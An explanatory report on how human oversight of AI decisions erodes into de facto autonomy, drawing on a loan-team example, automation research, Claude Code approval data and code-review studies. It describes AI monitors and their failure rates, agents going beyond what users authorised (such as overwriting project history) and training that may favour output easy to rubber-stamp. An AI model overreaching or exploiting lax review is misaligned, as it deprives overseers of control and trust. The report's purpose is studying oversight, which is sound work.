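# How supervised AI decisions become autonomous without anyone deciding so, and how organisations can detect it

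## What it means for a supervised system to become autonomous without a decision

Many organisations now use supervised decision systems, which are AI systems whose decisions take effect only after a person approves them, or while a person watches and can intervene. For example, a lender's software proposes to grant or refuse a loan, and a credit officer confirms the decision. An insurer's software proposes to deny a claim, and a doctor signs the denial. A self-driving test car acts immediately, while a safety driver watches and can take over. The reviewer is the person whose approval or intervention should control what the system does.

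Such an arrangement can stop working without anyone ending it. The reviewer gets more cases and less time for each, becomes less familiar with the underlying work, and starts approving whatever appears on the screen. The system then makes the decisions in practice, although a person still makes them on paper and no minutes record a choice to change this. In this report, "oversight drift" means this gradual change, which no one with authority has approved. To detect it, an organisation first has to be clear about what it expects a reviewer to be able to do.

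### Supervision before, during and after the act

A person can supervise a decision at three points. Approval comes before the act, and nothing happens until the reviewer agrees. Monitoring happens during the act, and the reviewer can stop or correct the system as it proceeds. Sampling comes afterwards, when the reviewer checks a portion of the decisions already in effect and reverses the bad ones where that is still possible.

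Approval is formally the strongest form of supervision because cases wait if the approver is inattentive. If a monitor is inattentive, the system carries on, and if someone who reviews a sample of decisions is inattentive, nobody notices a difference that week. But most of the pressure on approvers is to approve, because a waiting case annoys the applicant and shows up in the manager's figures, while a poorly examined case looks the same as a well examined one.

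*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) instead divides human oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. Written partly in response to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires natural persons to oversee high-risk systems, it defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone must assign the role, train the person who fills it and give that person a place in the organisation. The real-time layer includes both approval and monitoring, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In the systemic layer, people look at many cases together and retrain the system or redesign the work around it. In the compliance layer, people enforce regulations and contracts. The distinction between single cases and aggregates is useful for detecting oversight drift, because a reviewer working through a queue is unlikely to notice that her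 reviews have become less thorough over a year, while someone who looks at a year of her decisions together has a better chance.

### De facto autonomy and the usable override

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the degree to which it can decide on and execute actions independently. According to the paper, the software around the model may impose approval checkpoints that govern this autonomy. This definition works for the autonomy an organisation has granted, which an engineer can determine from the configuration, but it doesn't cover the person who approves actions at a checkpoint.

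A system has de facto autonomy when its output determines the outcome even though the rules assign the decision to a person. One way to identify this is to imagine that the system had made a wrong proposal instead. If the reviewer would have approved it just as readily, the system was making the decision.

Rubber-stamping is approving without an examination that could have led to a different answer. An officer who reads each file and could have disagreed is not rubber-stamping, even if she agrees four hundred times in a row. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) makes the same point about whole organisations: when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be good or the review may be a formality, and the approvals alone do not show which.

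An override is a reviewer's decision to reject, change or stop what the system proposes, and the override rate is the share of all proposals that reviewers reject or change. Two reviewers can have the same override rate but catch very different shares of the wrong proposals. If a system makes 400 proposals and 20 are wrong, one reviewer might reject exactly those 20. Another might reject 20 at random, which would include, on average, one wrong proposal and 19 correct ones. Both have an override rate of 5%. The catch rate (the share of wrong proposals that reviewers reject or correct) is 100% for the first reviewer and, on average, 5% for the second. The false override rate (the share of correct proposals that reviewers reject or change) is 0% for the first and, on average, 5% for the second.

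Catch rates are harder to measure than override rates because somebody has to know which proposals were wrong. Organisations can insert planted cases, which have a known right answer, into the normal queue. They can also use blind re-review, in which a second person decides a sampled case without seeing the system's proposal.

A catch rate describes what reviewers did. Whether they were in a position to do anything is a separate matter, and it depends on whether the override was usable. A usable override needs five things:

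- time to examine the case and to carry the override through;
- information, meaning the underlying evidence as well as the system's summary of it;
- skill to reach an answer without the system;
- authority to make a different answer stand;
- a working mechanism, such as a reject button or a brake that really does stop the decision.

Using the override must also carry no penalty. A reviewer who meets all five conditions but loses her bonus for slowness each time she disagrees does not have a usable override. Meeting one condition also does not make up for failing another. For example, an extra hour does not help a reviewer who cannot read a balance sheet.

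Kasneci and Kasneci arrive at nearly the same list. They use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for oversight in which the reviewer is not practically able to make an independent judgement. They recommend that organisations test whether reviewers have time, expertise, evidence, authority and organisational protection, which corresponds to the absence of a penalty. They treat the mechanism separately, under pathways for override and escalation. Their perspective article supports the definition, but it has no new data and does not estimate how common the condition is. Gaube and colleagues give a reason to take the condition seriously even before anything goes wrong. A badly designed arrangement makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, and everyone else then believes that a person is in control.

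### A loan team, step by step

Suppose a lender's credit officers have 480 minutes a day between them to review loan applications. Software reads each application and recommends granting or refusing it, but the lender's credit policy requires an officer to make every decision. Forty applications arrive each day, so the officers have an average of 12 minutes for each. That is enough time to check the payslips against the bank statements, form a view and compare it with the software's recommendation.

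Then the sales department puts the application form on the website, and 400 applications arrive each day. The team stays the same size because the software does the analysis, so each case should need less human work. The team now has 72 seconds for each application. Examining every file as before would take 4,800 minutes a day, ten times what the team has.

In practice the officers would spend more time on the doubtful applications. If they give the 30 most doubtful ones the old 12 minutes each, that takes 360 minutes and leaves 120 for the other 370, or about 19 seconds each. This is reasonable triage, and probably better than 72 seconds for everyone. But the officers have no time to find the doubtful cases themselves, so they sort by the software's own risk score. An application that the software gets wrong with high confidence will therefore be among the 370 that get about 19 seconds.

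Next, the software team adds an approve-all button that confirms every proposal on the screen. The officers asked for it because approving hundreds of cases that nobody doubts one by one is tedious. From then on, an officer can approve a file without opening it.

The customer service manager sets a target that every applicant gets an answer the same day. Applicants like this, and slow lenders lose them. An officer who spends 12 minutes overruling one proposal could have handled ten other cases in that time, and any of those still open in the evening now count against her. She is still allowed to overrule proposals, but doing so makes her more likely to miss the target.

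Finally, the two officers retire who had learned to judge applications before the software arrived. The lender hires replacements and trains them on the tool, which is quicker and cheaper than teaching them to judge applications themselves, and the queue clears as it did before. Even with 12 minutes and the complete file, a new officer may be unable to work out that the tool's proposal is wrong.

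Two of the five conditions still hold. The officers have the authority to refuse a proposal, and the reject button works. An auditor who checked only those two would pass the team. But the officers lost the time they needed when the web form was introduced, and the team lost skill as people retired. The button made it optional to look at the underlying evidence, and the target added a penalty.

Every step was recorded, in a sales plan, a release note, a service standard or a recruitment budget, but none of these documents mentions who decides on loans. Each person involved had a good reason for what they did, and none of them had the authority to hand lending decisions to software or thought they were doing so. There is also no specific date on which the handover happened. The lender could reverse the first three changes fairly quickly if it were willing to pay. Reversing the fourth would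 take as long as training an underwriter, and the people who could have trained one have left.

### Changes that look similar

The lender's credit committee could instead have decided to let the software grant all loans below a certain amount without human review. Each application might have the same outcome as under oversight drift, and the policy might be a good one, since software can be more consistent than tired officers. But making that decision deliberately requires somebody to compare the software's error rate with the officers', set a limit, arrange an appeal route and answer for the result. In the drifted team, nobody has made the comparison because everybody believes that an officer decides.

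Some cases fall between drift and decision. A manager may notice that the system has become autonomous and say nothing, perhaps because a nominal reviewer is convenient. The system is still autonomous in practice, but calling this drift is lenient. Whether to treat it as an unapproved change or an unadmitted decision depends on what the manager knew and had the power to change, which can't be determined from the sales plan and the release note.

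Gaube and colleagues list model drift, the decline of a system's performance over time, among the risks that human oversight exists to catch. Drift can happen without any change in the reviewers, but it is harder to notice when they catch few errors. Suppose the software's wrong proposals rise from 20 a day to 40. Officers who catch 80% of them would go from 16 justified overrides a day to 32, and somebody would ask why. Officers who catch 10% would go from two to four, which would look like normal daily variation.

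The lender could also give the system new work, such as small business loans in addition to household loans. Someone makes that decision, and it may even be recorded in the minutes, but it covers only the task and doesn't mention supervision. Officers who could override the system on a household application may lack the skill to do so on a set of company accounts. They work as carefully as before, but their approval is a much weaker check on the new cases.

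### What the older theories explain

People worried about idle supervisors long before machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She described a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates everything possible, leaving the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Skills decline without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be inexperienced when they have to take over. People also retrieve knowledge less well the less often they need it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The loan team faced this problem after its two retirements.

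Her strongest argument is that checking a computer's decisions can be "an impossible task" for a person. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the person cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules. The person can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the person has no sound basis for that judgement either.

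The argument is weaker than it sounds when applied to loans, because a credit officer does not have to keep pace with a chemical reaction and can telephone the applicant's employer to learn something the software never had. The argument holds in full only where the reviewer sees the same data as the system, has less time, and can add nothing, and the loan team ends up in roughly that position.

Bainbridge explains why operators lose their skills and why monitoring is hard. She does not explain how an organisation can automate without noticing, because the engineers in her plants automated openly and the problems came from the tasks they left to the operators. She also shows that people left with a dull job do not always accept the automation. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

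*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experimental work on two psychological effects of working with automation. Complacency, in which people stop properly checking automation that usually works, appears when other tasks compete for their attention. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. It leads to errors of omission, such as when an officer misses a forged payslip because the software didn't flag it, and errors of commission, such as when an officer refuses a sound applicant because the software proposed refusal, despite contrary bank statements in the file.

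The review found both tendencies in beginners and experts. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, and working in teams was no protection. Later experiments have looked more closely at how effort and skill affect these tendencies, but reminding officers to be careful is unlikely to help a lender much. Parasuraman and Manzey put attention at the centre of their model, which fits an officer with 400 cases. But the model takes that caseload as given, so it cannot explain why the sales department set it. It also explains little about the approve-all button, because an officer who never opens the file sees no contrary evidence to neglect.

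The other two theories concern organisations. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers had advised against launching below 53°F because cold might damage the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints; it was 36°F at liftoff. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls finding in the archives that NASA had a clear decision structure and consistently followed it, although she had expected to find managers who had broken rules. The engineers found O-ring problems after flights and made repairs, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each result that NASA accepted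 became the standard for the next review, so no single step looked large.

This explains why the loan team is calm. Each quarter without a scandal makes the previous quarter's way of working seem normal. The comparison with NASA is imperfect in two ways. NASA considered its warning signals and accepted them on the record, whereas the lender made no such assessment. NASA's engineers could also inspect damaged seals after a shuttle flight, but a loan that the software wrongly granted may take years to fail, and a person it wrongly refused never gets the chance to repay, so wrongful refusals leave no evidence.

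In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters patrolling northern Iraq shot down two US Army helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard, although the same radar aircraft was controlling both flights. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook attributes the accident in part to practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each group adjusts its routines to its own daily circumstances. The adjustments work locally, but the written rules no longer describe how the organisation works.

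Of the older ideas, practical drift comes closest to describing the loan team, which has a written credit policy and an approve-all button. But the idea applies only where a procedure is specific enough for practice to depart from it. The rule that "a credit officer decides every application" sets no minimum time and does not require opening the file, so an officer who presses approve-all without opening any files has arguably complied. This is an important gap for detection, because an inspector who compared practice with procedure would find no discrepancy.

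## Permission prompts in an AI coding agent

The lender's credit policy required an officer to decide every application but never required her to open the file. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a similar gap. It edits files and runs shell commands on a developer's own computer. Shell commands are typed instructions that can delete files, install software or send data elsewhere. Until August 2026, by default, it stopped before almost every such action, displayed it and waited for the developer to approve or refuse. This made the developer the reviewer, but the software could record only whether she clicked "yes", not whether she had read the command.

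Every answer passes through the product, so Anthropic can count approvals across its users, and in 2026 it published some of the counts.

### How users reduce the number of prompts

*Configure permissions*, a page in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, sets out three levels of approval. Claude Code can read and search files without approval. It needs approval to edit a file, and if the user answers "Yes, don't ask again", that answer lasts until the session ends. For a shell command, Claude Code saves the same answer as an allow-rule, which applies permanently to that command in that project.

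Users can also write allow-rules by hand, using an asterisk to stand for any text. A rule for `npm test` permits only the command that runs a project's tests, while a rule for `npm *` permits every command that starts with "npm". A rule that permits every command starting with "python" is much broader, because the agent can write a Python program that does almost anything and then run it. Anthropic warns that a rule for `devbox run *`, meant for running commands inside a development environment, also permits `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes files. Users can also write deny-rules, which override allow-rules.

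Bypass mode removes all prompts except those before commands that would wipe the disk or the user's home directory. Anthropic tells users to run it only in isolated environments where the agent cannot cause damage.

A developer might go through all of this in a few months. She clicks "don't ask again" for the test command because she approves it thirty times a day. Later she adds a rule for Python because the agent keeps writing small scripts. By then the remaining prompts are rare and irritating, and she starts her sessions in bypass mode. She has used only features the product offers, and no step required her to decide whether the agent should run commands that nobody reviews. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, also describes how always-allow choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do.

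Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow-rule by hand as of June 2026, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

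Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules like the Python one, which it considers essentially equivalent. It does not make clear whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those who have written rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who writes a rule writes one that permits almost anything. In the second, about half of rule writers do, which is roughly 24% of active users. Either way, these users are no longer prompted about the commands most able to do harm.

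### What users approve

When prompts do appear, users approve 97% of them. Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, which its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. That post gave an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic has not explained the difference.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, since most commands are safe. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for routine commands. To support its reading, it points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a piece of work, so they are evidently willing to refuse.

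But rejecting a plan means something different from rejecting a command. Users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", which Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes as the way to tell Claude what to change. Many of the 39% may be ordinary redrafting by users who were happy with most of the plan. A plan is also written in sentences about what the user wants, whereas a command prompt usually shows one line of code. We can conclude from the comparison that users engage with plans, but not how many dangerous commands they miss.

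Even an attentive developer may not learn much from that line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative because it displayed a command without its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Incident reports cannot show how often approval fails, because people don't file them when nothing goes wrong, but these reports do show that some users could reject a command but lacked the information to decide whether they should.

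Developers give mixed accounts of how carefully they check permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee who sometimes bypasses the prompts complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If developers really do this, it would be a sensible way to handle frequent prompts.

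Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. It covered seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading secrets such as passwords. Of those surveyed, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Code review can miss harmful actions because an agent can delete a database or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

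Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more casually. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

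### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Anthropic tested whether reviewers would catch a dangerous command planted in a permission prompt. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study, and they worked in an environment set up for it. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

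143 testers blocked the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, its automated check, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that it had allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
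|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the check also blocked, but only 5%, or six commands, of those it missed. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they give no sign that the testers tended to catch what the check missed.

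The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell over a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users of Claude Code reject 3% of all prompts for any reason, so the testers' late-session rate was not much higher, though the comparison is rough because the populations differ. Anthropic did not report how many testers fell into each group or how the vendor chose the moment for the swap. If the testers who had seen 50 prompts were the faster clickers, the fall would partly reflect differences between testers.

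Approval fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but probably not why testers were already approving about five in six dangerous commands near the start. They may have brought the habit from earlier work with agents, been unable to judge the commands, or not cared what happened to a test environment.

That last possibility is the study's most serious weakness as evidence about real developers, who have their own code to lose. Testers who know they are under evaluation may also pay more attention than usual, which would push the result the other way. Anthropic published the experiment when announcing a change that it was trying to justify. It also told readers that the change would make its models for long-running work more practical, so it had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The announcement does not list the commands or give the rate at which testers refused safe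 ones.

But the result would have to be very wrong for the prompts to be a reliable safeguard. If developers working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers did, they would still miss more than half.

The claim that the automated check is better deserves more caution, because a test that uses a clearly dangerous command favours it. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported testing the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes but had not agreed to it overwriting the project's history. Developers know what they meant by a request, and they do catch some of these actions when doing their own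 work. Anthropic took some of the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Another model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the tester study, this comparison covers real work. However, users chose their own mode, and people doing delicate work on live systems may have preferred manual approval because of the danger.

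Yan's experiment *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) offers a partial check from outside the company. In it, 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Yan compared asking participants to approve every action, having a model choose which actions to refer to them, and applying standing rules they had written in advance. The model referred all 7 overreaching actions. As Salerno and colleagues summarise the results, the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked. Participants who wrote rules mostly chose "ask", so they still had to decide when the prompt appeared. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since an action that exceeds the task can still be welcome.

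### Whether experienced users watch instead

In the users' defence, they may have moved their attention somewhere more useful. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while at 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work from when Claude starts until it stops.

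Anthropic interprets this as a change in how these users supervise, from approving actions beforehand to monitoring them as they happen. It concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people are in a position to intervene. The tester study supports the advice against requiring approval, since a required click evidently guarantees little oversight.

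It is less clear whether the interruptions amount to supervision of dangerous actions. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for a large sample of them. In 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern among developers, of whom 65% named a misunderstood task as a reason to intervene and 34% named a risky or destructive command. An interruption can correct a bad approach partway through a long task, but a deletion may finish before the user can stop it.

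Anthropic lists other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how users supervise the agent, and the default settings made new users more likely to approve each action. There may also be a selection effect. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February was an unusually heavy user and may have behaved differently from the start.

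*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, provides an independent measure of how often users intervene. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they worked, and sent a correction after about 46% of their prompts. They object often, but mostly after the agent has finished a turn, when a correction can still fix the code but cannot recall data that the agent has sent out.

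Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who give agents more freedom compensate elsewhere, and found none in the safeguards that developers used. Developers who reported more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often in 48 of the 77 combinations of development activity and action type. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. The survey did not measure interruptions against autonomy, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's reading. But it suggests that many experienced users supervise the quality of the work much more closely than the hazards of the agent's actions.

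### Whether the design wears the reviewer down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) blames the design of agents more than the people who use them. A user has to get her own task done while overseeing the agent that does it. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, and it asks for approval when its process requires it, whether or not she is ready to judge. The paper describes the result as "oversight degrades the overseer": she falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests, and over time she loses skill, as Bainbridge's operators did.

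Developers commonly use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems, a step that Bainbridge's process plants did not have. If a tired reviewer approves a confident, fluent summary without checking it, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training can favour output that is easy to approve over output that helps a person find problems. Approval rates would then rise as scrutiny fell, without anyone intending it.

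The tester study fits the part of this argument about fatigue. It provides no evidence about the loss of skill, because the catch rate fell within single sessions, which are too short for people to forget how to read a shell command. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper without an experiment of its own, and they take their evidence for longer-term decline from other research on automation and AI use. They describe the training loop as a possibility and do not identify an agent that has changed in this way.

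They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Anthropic's figures suggest that users do adapt, partly by turning the prompts off.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with a second objection, that better explanations and logs would solve the problem, but they point out that people can trust a wrong explanation and that no interface can fix a reviewer's fatigue. Their proposals include grouping related actions so that the reviewer sees a finished unit of work, having machines do the checks that need no judgement, and rotating people out of the reviewing role. They would also bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. This last proposal is hard to apply to Claude Code, because the person reviewing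 a command is nearly always the person waiting for it to run.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs (displays of exactly which lines have changed) were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. This result supports giving reviewers something more concrete to look at, but it may only reflect that careful developers are more likely to inspect diffs.

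### A default that Anthropic chose

In response, Anthropic stopped relying on the prompts. It introduced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and released it to all users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 7 August it announced that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Later versions of Claude Code extended this default to interactive terminal sessions and VS Code sessions on every plan.

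In auto mode, the agent can generally read files and edit them inside the project without a check. For most riskier actions, the second model reviews the user's requests and the action the agent is attempting, and blocks actions it judges dangerous or unauthorised. It does not see the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. Claude usually tries another approach after a block. The prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Auto mode also disables very broad allow-rules, such as the Python one, which would otherwise let commands skip the check.

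The effect therefore depends on how a user worked before. Someone who ran everything in bypass mode gains a check, but Anthropic conceded in its earlier post that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who read every command carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The users' gradual loosening of permissions and Anthropic's switch both reduce the number of actions that a person approves. But Anthropic compared error rates, set conditions under which the prompts come back, announced a date and publicly took responsibility for the result. It also published evidence that others can dispute. The developer who collected allow-rules made no such comparison, and her employer may not know the rules exist.

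However, Anthropic made this decision, and the code belongs to its customers. If an employer had told its auditors that "a developer approves every command", a software update could make that statement false. Anthropic promised to email the administrators of enterprise accounts before the change reached them, and administrators can set a different starting mode or turn auto mode off. An administrator who considers the new default and keeps it has made a decision for the organisation, but if nobody reads the email, its developers work under a new form of supervision that no one there has approved.

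## Code review at a company that doubled its output with AI

In many software companies, another person checks an agent's work after the developer who approves its commands. The developer submits the finished change as a pull request, which is a proposal to add it to the shared code. A colleague reads the changed lines, comments on anything that looks wrong, and approves or rejects the proposal, often after the developer has revised it. The approved change is then merged into the shared code. Reviewers look for bugs, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) also lists learning how the code works and sharing responsibility for it as purposes of review.

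*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed this process at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company gave the researchers its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and took no part in the analysis. By the end of that period, about 90% of new pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work. The company deploys pull requests automatically, so a colleague's review was probably the last time a person looked at a change before it went live.

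### Twice the work for each reviewer

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, which implies that the number of active developers grew by about half. The number of people reviewing also grew by about half, but because each developer was opening twice as many pull requests, the number per reviewer doubled.

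The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. This is evidence against the simplest way of gaming the target, which is to split the same work into smaller pull requests. It also means that the amount of code to read grew by more than the number of pull requests, which doubled.

The company coped mainly by having software review the code. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with a human review fell from 89% to 68%. AI reviews became more common than human reviews shortly after the target was announced.

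The remaining human review became less substantive. He and his colleagues call a review substantive if it includes a comment written by a person, and silent if the reviewer only approves. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed at roughly half. The median reviewer gave about three commented reviews a month throughout but roughly twice as many silent approvals as before, so almost all of a typical reviewer's extra work was approving without comment.

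### Percentages of a growing total

The share fell from 89% to 68% while the total number of pull requests tripled, so the percentages alone don't show the full change. The table below scales the counts to every 100 pull requests that the company handled at the start. The results are approximate because the table assumes that the percentages and the volume have the same starting point. He and colleagues measure volume from January to April 2025 but do not give a starting month for the 89% and 39%.

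| | Start | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| Human review without a written comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |

The share of pull requests without human review roughly tripled, from 11% to 32%, while the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number without human review therefore rose about ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 ÷ 0.11), and by April 2026 it nearly equalled the company's total at the start. People were also commenting on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, so a manager who counted only those would have concluded that human oversight was growing. A manager who tracked only the share without human review would have underestimated how much their number had grown.

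The assumption about the starting point seems reasonable, because the table roughly agrees with the figures for individual reviewers. If 1.5 times as many reviewers gave 1.7 times as many commented reviews, each gave about 10% more on average, which is close to the median, which stayed flat. Silent approvals per reviewer would have grown by a factor of 1.9, and the median did roughly double. If we instead start from about 48%, the highest share of merged pull requests with substantive review before the target, the number of commented reviews still rises by about a third.

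### What a silent approval may mean

A reviewer who approves code without commenting may still have read every line and found nothing wrong, and automated reviewers may already have caught the small errors that people used to comment on. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company, and 71% of those asked said that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent. A reviewer can also write a comment without reading much of the code, so a comment doesn't prove that the review was careful.

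Other answers in the survey are less reassuring. Since AI-assisted coding arrived, 47% said, they had more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said this happened less often. Pressure to review faster had increased for 42% and decreased for 13%. One interviewee said of people waiting for their code to be reviewed that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

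Reviewers may have less information as well as less time. In the same survey, 49% said it had become more common for authors to be unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said it had become less common. One interviewee used to review reliable colleagues' code less rigorously, but now felt that every pull request needed as much scrutiny as an intern's. When people wrote their own code, a hurried reviewer could assume that the author understood it, but if an agent wrote the code and the author didn't read it, an approval without comment may mean that nobody has understood the change.

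These are self-reports from a different company, where 9% of invited developers responded, but reviewers elsewhere have shown a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents, and found that as they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that open-source AI projects generally had less human review where there was more evidence of automation.

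The evidence from open-source software is mixed, though. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026. They also found that agent-written changes can appear to get more or less independent review than human-written ones, depending on whether the developer who launched the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author.

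### From practice to policy

At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of the company's merged pull requests took about 66 hours or more to go from first commit (the first saved version of the change) to merge. By early 2026 this figure had fallen, because more pull requests bypassed substantive human review. For pull requests that did receive such a review, the equivalent figure rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak near 114, and was still around 73 in early 2026.

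Late in the period, the company began sending a growing share of pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues mention this as a complication for their estimates of waiting time, but do not describe the conditions for automatic approval. Automated review had long been more common than human review by then, so the policy formalised a practice that was already widespread.

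This case only partly fits the idea of oversight drift. The company evidently did not enforce human review of every pull request, because 11% had none even at the start. Some of the later fall in human review must also come from automatic approval, which somebody chose to introduce. However, He and colleagues describe the shift to automated review as a reaction to the volume of code. They report a decision to double output, but no decision before automatic approval to have people review a smaller share of the code.

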